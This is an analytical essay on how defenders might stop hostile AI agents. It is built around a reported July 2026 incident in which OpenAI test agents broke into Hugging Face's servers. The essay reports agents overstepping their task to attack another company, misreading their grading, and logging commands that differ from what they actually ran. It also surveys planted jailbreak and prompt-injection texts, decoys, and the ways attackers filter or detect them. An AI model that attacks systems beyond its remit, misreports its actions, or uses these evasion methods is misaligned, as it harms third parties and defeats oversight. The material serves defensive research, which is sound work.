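Taking over the agent is the hardest aim to achieve with text, because the agent has to put a stranger's instructions above its own. A defender who wants it to obey many different orders needs something close to a universal jailbreak. A long search would help most with this aim.

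### What Hugging Face could see

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to attack it. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it ran the models with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that normally block such work.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents first got into Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for that day, or one every 11 seconds. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across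 several clusters of servers in under 13 hours.

Most of this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", and the company shut the agents out on Monday 13 July. If it first noticed them that same Monday, at most 1,130 of the 17,600 actions had yet to happen. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

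Three days after shutting the agents out, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it. It thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one with published weights. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies didn't realise they were investigating the same incident until 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials.

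The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR, which evaluates AI systems, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. There were about 700 agents, which Hugging Face had described as a single "agent", and they exchanged messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

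Even with the transcripts, the investigators needed six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 worth of AI use, and they still expected to have missed errors. Hugging Face had none of the agents' private reasoning, so it had to work out what they were doing from their commands, many of which were encrypted.

### Do results on aligned models carry over?

A jailbreak usually relies on the model's training to follow its user's instructions. An attacking agent has no similar training to obey text it finds in a victim's files, and its developer may have trained it to ignore such text. Success rates for jailbreaks of aligned models therefore don't apply to a defender's attempt to take over an attacking agent, especially one with harmful aims of its own.

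The same arithmetic applies to a search against a hostile AI system. The number of queries needed depends on the chance that each try works and on what the searcher learns from failures, whatever the target's aims are.

The July agents fall between the two cases. No person was misusing them, but they weren't trying to do harm for its own sake either. They were trying to pass a test and used forbidden means. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One called it malicious and stayed out. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. Text meant to trigger refusals would have had little effect here, partly because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the agents' tendency to refuse.

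The agents were much more willing to follow instructions from one another. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Some agents agreed to risky experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests, because other agents asked them to. Text from a stranger can evidently redirect an agent like this, but these strangers were working on the same kind of test and offered information that might help with it. A victim's message would have had to pass for a message from one of these other agents.

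Impersonating an agent also became harder during the attack. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some of the agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically. But agents signed only 429 of more than 63,000 messages, and at least one seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

The agents' biggest mistake was about how OpenAI would grade them. To pass, an agent had to submit a secret string as proof that it had broken into a program. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the string. They didn't submit it because they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents' attempts to learn about it led to the attack on Hugging Face.

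One true sentence about the grading might have removed most of the agents' reason for the attack. OpenAI could have written it, but Hugging Face couldn't, because it didn't know at the time that there was a test. The episode also shows the risk of misleading an agent, since the false assumption wasted days of the agents' work and led them into another company's servers.

A defender can sometimes mislead an agent without fully understanding it. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal test solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the grader. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the hour when the most agents joined. These systems classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. If they are roughly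 right, a file of fake solutions could have attracted most of the agents, even though the theory behind it was incomplete.

### The defender and the red team

| | Red team | Hugging Face in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Known from the start | Unknown until a week after the attack |
| Number of tries | Up to hundreds of thousands | At most one per action, or about 17,600 |
| Ability to reset | A new conversation whenever needed | None; the agents' shared notes survived their own restarts |
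| Visibility of the result | A written reply, a grade or a block | Later commands, many of them encrypted |
| Time | Hours to months | About two and a half days, mostly over a weekend |
| Does the opponent learn? | Not until the developer changes the safeguards | Yes, through the message board |

The figure of 17,600 is generous because it assumes that every action, including those on other companies' systems, exposed an agent to new text from Hugging Face. The two and a half days is Hugging Face's own estimate of how long the agents spent inside its infrastructure, given in a passage of *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* that skybrian reposted.

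Poor visibility would have hurt a search even with many contacts. Most of the agents' actions failed anyway, as Fortune (2026) reports from Hugging Face's account, so when an agent abandons a file after reading a planted sentence, the defender can't easily tell whether the sentence was the cause. Suppose agents abandon 80% of files without the sentence and 90% with it. By the usual statistical standards, a defender would need about 200 contacts with the sentence and 200 without it to detect the difference, whereas a red team that can read the model's replies might see the effect in the first one.

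An agent may also produce misleading evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained commands whose recorded version differed from what the agent had run. These were small experiments aimed at the imagined grader, but they give a defender some reason to check when an agent announces that it has stopped.

Red teams can usually treat each conversation as a fresh start. The July agents worked in environments that sometimes restarted and wiped their recent history, but messages on the board remained. When one agent tried a risky experiment on its own environment and never reported back, others noticed and warned everyone not to repeat it. If a text had stopped one agent, others could have warned everyone about it too.

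The agents didn't always understand what had happened, though. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover, while others realised that their credentials no longer worked. A defender might get several tries before an agent understood that somebody was working against it.

A failed prompt also does more harm to a defender than to a red team, which loses a query and perhaps a few cents. A defender who leaves an intruder running to try another prompt gives it more time to do damage, and some intruders need little time. In *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, Tracebit had ten leading models attack a cloud account in a controlled test environment over 951 runs and measured how quickly they could gain administrator control. The best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average. Canaries, which are decoy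 resources that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, gave the defender about eight minutes' warning.

At the average pace of Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge, a defender could make 11 tries in eight minutes, but that would leave no time to contain the attack. Tracebit sells canaries and built the test environment itself, so its figures may not be typical of real attacks. The agents inside Hugging Face took hours to move from one server to several clusters. That is slower, but still short compared with the 27 to 100 hours that skilled people spent on successful searches against Anthropic's classifiers.

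### One contact, 20 contacts and 1,000 contacts

With no useful feedback, a defender can only keep trying different texts. If each has an independent chance of working, the repeated-sampling formula gives these chances of at least one success:

| Chance that one contact works | 1 contact | 20 contacts | 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | Almost 100% |
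| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.5% |

A defender with only one contact depends entirely on already having a good text. Twenty contacts help if the text is fairly good, and a thousand would make up for quite a poor one, as long as the contacts are independent.

A defender's attempts often won't be independent. Suppose a defender has a single text with a 10% chance of working every time on the attacker's model and a 90% chance of never working. Showing it to 1,000 copies of the model still gives a 10% chance of success. To get the benefit in the table, the defender needs 1,000 different texts that don't all fail for the same reason.

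Even the bottom row may be optimistic for taking over a well-defended model. UK AISI's automated search succeeded where random tries had failed because each result guided the next query, and a defender who can't read the results can't search this way. The top row may be closer to the truth for triggering refusals in an ordinary commercial model.

### The provider and other victims

Unlike the organisation under attack, the company that runs the attacking model can read its inputs and outputs and can turn the model off.

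Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the provider used this power. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group had directed Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group told Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity company on defensive tests, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

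Claude was an aligned model being misused, so convincing evidence that the tests were not authorised might have made it refuse. But the targets would have had to show Claude that evidence without knowing what the group had told it. Anthropic did not need to persuade Claude. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

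A provider has to notice the attack before any of this helps. On 27 June, about two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents taking the same test but decided they didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it was over. It blocked the test the day it made the connection, and within three days it had shut down all work on the family of research models involved and locked away their weights.

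An earlier, apparently unplanned shutdown shows how effective this can be. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but doesn't know why. Attack-related messages on the board then fell sharply, though partly because the agents had found little of use.

The attacker may have downloaded a model with published weights and be running it on their own machines, in which case defenders can't ask a provider to cut off access. Hugging Face considered this possible for days after the July attack.

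Targets can improve their chances by sharing what they see. Suppose each of 30 targets gets 20 contacts with agents running on the same model, and each contact has a 0.1% chance of success. One target working alone has about a 2% chance of finding a text that works. If all 30 try different texts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. The successful target would then have to recognise its success and tell the others before the attack ended.

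It is hard for organisations to work together that fast when they may not know they share an attacker. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half of the evidence about the July attack and had been in touch about it since 17 July, but they still needed three more days to put the evidence together. Pooling is therefore more likely to help with the same model's next attack than with the current one.

### Long attacks, many copies and models on sale

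The number of contacts alone doesn't rule out a search, because some attacks last long enough for many tries. The 17,600 actions in July are less than 3% of the queries in UK AISI's automated search, but they exceed the 3,000 to 11,000 queries that skilled people may have used to beat similar classifiers.

But those people could read replies from a known model and start again whenever they liked, and Hugging Face could do neither. Also, a defender who understands an attack well enough to experiment on it can often shut the attacker out, as Hugging Face did. Experimenting makes more sense when the defender can't do that, for instance because an agent has spread to machines they don't control. A defender would have the best chance of searching successfully during an attack like that, if it lasted for weeks and left readable traces.

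A defender facing 700 identical agents could show each one a different text at the same time. If each text had a 1% chance of working, at least one would almost certainly work, and it would probably work on many of the other agents too.

Stopping one copy achieves little, because a defender who wants to end an attack may need to succeed with every agent, while someone looking for a jailbreak needs only one success. Even a text that stops 99% of agents would leave about seven of the 700 running, and the chance of stopping all of them would be 0.99^700, or less than 0.1%. The agent that refused to take part in July made no visible difference to the attack. Stopping the main coordinators might have mattered more, but Hugging Face couldn't see the message board to find out which agents they were.

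The best objection is that a defender may be able to identify the model and buy access to it. They could run a proper search on their own account, as a red team would, and use the result on the attacker. This would have been possible in principle with Claude in the espionage campaign. In the July incident, this approach could have been used against only about 5% of the agents, because the research model was not on sale. Even METR's investigators and OpenAI's researchers couldn't query that model after the incident.

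The commercial version may also behave differently from the attacking one. The GPT-5.6 agents in July ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. A prompt that stops the commercial version might work only by reinforcing safeguards that the attacking version lacks.

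The provider may also block the search. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attack logs, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. A defender who sent a commercial model thousands of attempted jailbreaks would look even more like an attacker and risk a ban.

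These obstacles don't refute the objection. Brief contact rules out most searches on the attacking agent itself, but a defender could still use a jailbreak that they or others had found on a similar model, as long as it was ready when the agent arrived.

### Plans for responding to rogue AI

Published plans for dealing with rogue AI rely on methods other than jailbreaks. The research organisation RAND ran four sessions of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan made in advance. Jailbreaks were not among these priorities, although rapid analysis of the AI would be a first step towards finding one.

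Participants also wanted to know quickly who was behind the attack, because they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether it was China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A defender choosing what to write to an agent has the same problem, because text that triggers refusals suits a misused model but may do nothing to a system with harmful aims of its own.

Another RAND study, by Michael Vermeer, considers technical ways to stop an AI system that has escaped human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists the study's options as "tool AI", shutting down the internet, and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics over a wide area. Gruetzemacher's own framework for a system that deliberately resists control starts with closer monitoring, isolation and "countermeasure AI", then escalates to cutting off networks, computing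 and finally power. Countermeasure AI could conceivably include programs that send hostile prompts, but the framework mentions persuasion as something an AI might use to resist removal.

These plans are for catastrophes far larger than the July intrusion, and leaving jailbreaks out doesn't mean that the planners tested and rejected them. But in an emergency, cutting off an AI system's power or network has the advantage of working even if nobody knows which model is running or what text would influence it.

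## What defenders can prepare before the contact

A defender who can't search for a working text during an attack can search beforehand, on models they can query freely, and leave the result where an intruding agent is likely to read it. The text might go in a file of fake passwords, a web page or a decoy server's greeting, and nobody has to be watching when the agent reads it.

### Doing the search in advance

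A defender who practises on a surrogate model has most of what a red team has, including thousands of tries, fresh starts, readable replies and plenty of time. But they don't know which model will attack them or what its operator will have told it, and they usually can't revise the jailbreak text to suit the attacker once it is in place. They therefore depend on text that worked on the surrogate models also working on the attacking one.

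*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, an early defence of this kind. Mantis runs decoy services that look easy to break into. When an agent breaks into one, the service's reply includes text that a person wouldn't see on the screen. One version leads the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, and the other gets it to run a command that gives the defender control of the machine running the agent.

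Tests of Mantis used three attacking programs, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three deliberately vulnerable practice machines. Without Mantis, the programs broke in on 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the set-up. With Mantis, they broke in on fewer than 3% of 450 runs, and the trap worked on about 95%.

Pasquini and colleagues wrote Mantis's text by hand and didn't tailor it to either model. Text that seemed to help the agent finish its attack worked better than text telling it to ignore its instructions. So Mantis mostly misled agents about how to reach their goals, which is probably easier than getting them to abandon those goals.

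Lee and Park (2026), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, automated the search. Their program AutoGuard, first posted in 2025, produces hidden text for websites that is meant to make malicious agents refuse to continue. A language model writes a candidate text, an attacking agent reads it on a test website, and another model judges whether the agent refused. If it didn't, the first model revises the text. PAIR uses much the same loop, but AutoGuard counts a refusal as success. AutoGuard then compares the successful candidates over 500 rounds of ten trials each and keeps the best. Few intruders would contact a defender 5,000 times, but the defender can run that many trials on a surrogate model beforehand.

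The attacking agents had instructions to collect personal information, write divisive comments on news articles or look for security flaws. Lee and Park disguised these instructions with known jailbreak techniques, as a real attacker might.

| Text on the website | Attack succeeded | Agent explicitly refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 13.2% |
| Handwritten order to refuse | 73.2% | 20.9% |
| Handwritten legal warning | 71.1% | 22.3% |
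| Text found by AutoGuard | 9.1% | 80.9% |

The handwritten texts barely helped, so nearly all of the gain came from the search. Handwritten text worked for Mantis, but that text was meant to mislead agents, not to make them refuse.

### Triggering refusals in the middle of an attack

An agent exploring a company's network may have read tens of thousands of tokens before it reaches any planted text. According to Cox, strings that stop a model in a short exchange mostly fail by then. Tracebit therefore tested candidates for its context bombs on agents doing routine work in a small simulated cloud account, discarded most of the candidates, and tried the rest in a larger account. A good surrogate seems to need to reproduce the attacker's situation as well as its model.

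The larger account held about 300 resources, and configuration mistakes opened ten attack routes. Tracebit told the agents to act as a red team and do as much as they could without destroying anything. In half of the comparison, one decoy secret contained text on a subject that the model or its provider treats as off limits. Most of the subjects were unrelated to hacking, because an agent that has reached the decoy is clearly willing to hack. Sensitive biology worked on the Western models, and topics politically sensitive in China worked on the Chinese ones.

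Across five models and 152 runs, the share of runs in which the agent gained administrator control fell from 57% to 5%, and the share in which it also planted a lasting foothold fell from 36% to 1%. The rate of administrator control fell from 93% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 64% to 6% for GLM 5.2. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, completing at least one route of attack in 22% of runs, down from 80%.

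These figures measure what the agents achieved, which is a better guide to harm than how often they refused, but 152 runs is only about 15 per model in each condition. If Opus 4.8's true rate of reaching administrator control with the text in place were 18%, it would have about a 5% chance of failing 15 times in a row. The comparison account also had no decoys, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the decoy. A plain decoy probably explains little of the fall, since the best models took critical actions quickly in Tracebit's earlier test with ordinary canaries.

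Tracebit has a commercial interest in the result, because it began selling canaries with context bombs the same week it published the research. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* repeats the company's figures but doesn't report an independent test. Tracebit has published the strings, so other researchers can try them.

### Planting false information

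*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) collects 15 techniques for defending against attacking agents, most of which rely on deception. A defender might plant a note saying that every known flaw has been fixed, or one pointing to valuable files that don't exist. Other techniques flood the agent with false leads or trap it in loops.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues refined the texts on GPT-4o and then tested them on that model and three others. Across all techniques and hiding places, the texts succeeded on average 55% of the time on GPT-4o, 62% on Llama 3.1, 64% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did no worse on the models they weren't developed on, which is encouraging for a defender who doesn't know which model is attacking. But for the deceptive techniques, the researchers counted a success whenever the false information entered the agent's notes, and an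 agent can write down a false lead and still break in.

The researchers also ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines, three times each with defences and three times without. The attacker was PentestGPT, a program running on GPT-4o. It never broke into a defended machine, which is the 100% success rate reported in the paper's abstract. But on four of the machines it also failed in all three undefended runs, so those four provide no evidence that the defences worked. The complete attacks used only GPT-4o, the model on which the researchers had refined the texts.

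Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) tested nine deception techniques on seven newer models, in 773 runs of up to two hours each. Its results isolate the effect of deception because both sides of the comparison had ordinary canaries, which avoids the problem with the July test, and because Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a block by the provider.

With all nine techniques in place, the share of runs in which an agent reached at least one objective fell from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. One of the most effective techniques was a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys. Used alone, it cut successful runs across four of the models from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Another technique gave GLM 5.3 encrypted files to crack, which raised its average time to a first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but GLM still reached an objective in all ten runs.

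### How far the results apply to an unknown attacker

To estimate how well a prepared text would work on an unfamiliar agent, a defender needs to know how the researchers chose the text, what they counted as success, and whether the attacker could respond to it.

| Defence | Was the text tuned on the tested models? | Did the attacker adapt? | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis (Pasquini and colleagues) | No, general handwritten text | No | Attack failed and the agent fell into the trap |
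| Cloak, Honey, Trap (Ayzenshteyn and colleagues) | On one of four | Yes, in separate tests | False information in the agent's notes, or the intended behaviour; in full attacks, no break-in |
| AutoGuard (Lee and Park) | Yes, on most of them | Yes, with a filter | Explicit refusal, with attack success reported separately |
| Context bombs, July 2026 (Cox) | Yes, with topics matched to the model | No | Fewer runs reaching administrator control |

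The largest effects on recent models come from text that the researchers selected on those same models. An unfamiliar model might respond less. Suppose a text stops 90% of attacks by the models it was tuned on and 10% of attacks by others. If a defender thinks there is an even chance that the attacker will use one of the first group, the text has a 50% chance of working (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%), provided that the agent reads it. (These figures are invented.)

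A defender can improve the odds by planting several texts, each tuned on a different family of models. Tracebit's strings suit this approach because strings on different subjects stop different models. However, Fable 5's safeguards prevented Tracebit from testing that model in its simulated account, so a defender may be unable to practise on it either.

### Attackers who expect planted text

An attacker who knows about these defences can have another model remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. Lee and Park tried this against AutoGuard, and the attack success rate rose back to 79% for collecting personal information and 84% for writing divisive comments. With the filter, each page took about three times as long and cost 32% more. That might discourage someone collecting data from millions of pages, but probably not someone attacking one valuable company.

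Lee and Park respond by disguising the real information so that the filter deletes it along with the planted text. This cut the agents' success rate at collecting personal information to 8%. The agents still wrote divisive comments 97% of the time, but the comments were no longer related to the article.

An attacker can also warn the agent about traps. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that a warning in the agent's instructions cut the success rate of their traps from 84% to 1%. But with the warning, GPT-4o also rejected 94% of harmless material, which would make it nearly useless as an attacker. A majority vote among several detectors was a better compromise: 14.2% of traps still worked, and the vote rejected 25% of harmless material. If the traps are independent, an agent that meets ten of them would still fall for at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.142)^10, or about 78%.

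This suggests that attackers have to choose between being fooled and distrusting everything, though later evidence makes the choice look easier. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested attacking agents on honeypots, which are whole decoy systems, and gave some of the agents guidance on how to recognise them. The guidance raised the share of honeypots the agents identified from 19% to 97%, while they mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. The study used three reasoning models and 1,544 attack reports. Both groups saw almost the same telltale signs, but the agents without guidance didn't read them as evidence of a trap.

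Those agents were looking for known signs of widely used open-source honeypots. A real attacker might lack that advantage, because a defender who builds a new decoy doesn't have to reproduce those signs. But a defender who uses a standard decoy unchanged should expect informed attackers to recognise it. Cordeiro and colleagues also found that attackers can disable some honeypots or make them report false information.

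Text that triggers refusals is different because it may stop an agent that recognises it as a trap. If the provider runs a safety classifier, that classifier can still block the exchange, so the attacker would have to remove the text before it reached the model. Nobody appears to have published a test of context bombs against attackers who know about them, and Lee and Park's earlier filter is the closest substitute. There is little research on informed attackers in general. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) notes that comparatively little is known about how an attacking model can work out whether a target is a decoy.

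Knowing about decoys can also slow an attacker down. Cox writes that in Tracebit's earlier research, agents warned of possible deception were significantly less likely to do the worst damage. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a similar result from a study of 130 professional red-teamers, who made less progress when told that deception might be present, even if they couldn't identify the decoys. So a vague warning may help the defender, although specific guidance helps the attacker.

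In Tracebit's October tests, the combined deception techniques stopped Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber in all 40 runs, but GPT-6 Astra still reached an objective in eight of ten. It took 81 minutes on average, up from nine without the deception. Tracebit, which concedes that "we're naturally biased", says that stronger models are harder to deceive and expects its published research to end up in training data. Defenders may therefore need to replace a text that works this year with a new one next year, which would mean repeating the search.

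### Models without refusals

Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, objects that context bombs work only against agents with guardrails. He expects attackers to use models without guardrails more often as more people run models on their own machines. Tracebit hasn't tested context bombs on models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed.

The objection may also apply to some models that do have refusals. Tracebit reached the Chinese models through Chinese providers, and judging by the message in its illustration of an attack, a provider's content filter seems to have stopped DeepSeek. GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi all have published weights, so an attacker can run a local copy without the provider's filter. The July results may therefore overstate the effect on local copies.

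A model can still follow instructions in the text it reads after its refusals have been removed. Lee and Park tested AutoGuard on a version of Llama 3.3 modified in this way, and the attack success rate fell to zero for collecting personal information and for looking for security flaws. For divisive comments, it fell from 86% to 23%. They suggest that the model was following the planted text as an instruction. The model was apparently not among the five they used to tune the text, so the result is also some evidence of transfer. But this is only one model, and a stronger one might be better at telling its operator's instructions from a stranger's.

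No model yet reliably distinguishes data from instructions. According to Help Net Security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, because language models don't inherently separate the two. The weakness that exposes companies' own agents to attack also gives defenders a way to influence an intruder.

Deception is another option, and it doesn't depend on refusals. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that remains useful even after the attacker has found a working exploit. Before deployment, a language model plans decoys from the application's source code. Once an agent touches a decoy, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the service. In one set of experiments, every successful exploit hit the copy rather than the real service. This defence can prevent damage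 even if the agent follows its own instructions perfectly, as long as the router identifies it in time.

### Harm to legitimate agents and the risk of striking back

Text that stops a hostile agent can also stop a legitimate one. When Lee and Park put AutoGuard's text on the websites in WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary online tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 13.1% to 4.4%. Rewording the text to spare legitimate agents removed the problem, but it lowered the refusal rate of malicious agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than ten percentage points. Lee and Park recommend putting the stronger text only on sensitive pages, such as member directories.

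Cox suggests choosing strings that affect models the organisation doesn't use. This would protect its own agents, but leave it exposed to an attacker who uses the same model as the organisation. Placing the strings among an account's secrets also helps, because an intruder is more likely than an agent with a specific job to open every secret.

Even a decoy without planted instructions can catch a legitimate agent. In one trial in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a legitimate agent that already had the right key found a fake one, chose it instead, and lost its access. The assumption in ordinary software that no honest user will touch a decoy is therefore unsafe for AI agents that explore. *Optional Traps* recommends narrow, reversible penalties, such as the 15-minute block in that trial.

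Taking control of the attacker's machine carries a more serious risk. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that this version of Mantis raises legal and ethical problems. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation and has no exception for victims who strike back. The machine may also belong to someone who meant no harm. If Hugging Face had used this technique in July, it could have broken into OpenAI. An attacker can also limit what the defender gains by running the agent on an isolated machine. The endless folders and the refusal texts avoid most of this risk because they work entirely on the defender's own systems.

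### When the agent carries on

A decoy can raise an alarm even if the text inside it has no effect. In the July tests of context bombs, no agent completed an attack path without setting off an alert. A defender therefore loses little by putting a text in a decoy, even when unsure whether it will work on an unknown model.

Ghifiardi measured the value of the alert separately from the value of ordinary repairs. A small model with 4 billion parameters attacked a test service that leaked a real key, and took the protected records in all 20 runs. When Ghifiardi closed the leak, the model failed in all 20 runs. It also failed in all 20 when Ghifiardi replaced the leak with a fake key, but in 19 of those runs it used the fake key and the system cut it off. Closing the leak was enough to prevent the theft, but the decoy also let defenders identify the attacker and block it automatically.

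The position of the decoy mattered. In an earlier trial with a larger model, the agent ignored decoys placed near the real leak and went straight for the leak itself. Each of the two set-ups was run only once, but it makes sense that an agent with a working route has no reason to explore. In a separate cloud test, a scripted intruder logged in to a decoy, and the system was refusing its requests about 0.3 seconds later. With a response that fast, an eight-minute warning is ample if the defender has decided in advance what the system should do.

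Deception can also give defenders more time to act on an alert. Five minutes into Tracebit's October runs, agents had reached an objective in 41 of the 71 runs with ordinary canaries and in none of the 70 with all nine deception techniques added. Some of the delayed agents succeeded later, but a defender who acted on the alert could have shut them out by then.

A decoy can also give defenders some of the feedback they otherwise lack. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a honeypot that adapts its replies to an attacking agent's behaviour. In tests on eight agents, it got the agent to reveal its API key, the credential a program uses to access and pay for a model, in 18.8% of runs. A defender who passed that key to the model's provider could help it find and close the attacker's account, without needing any text that jailbreaks the model.
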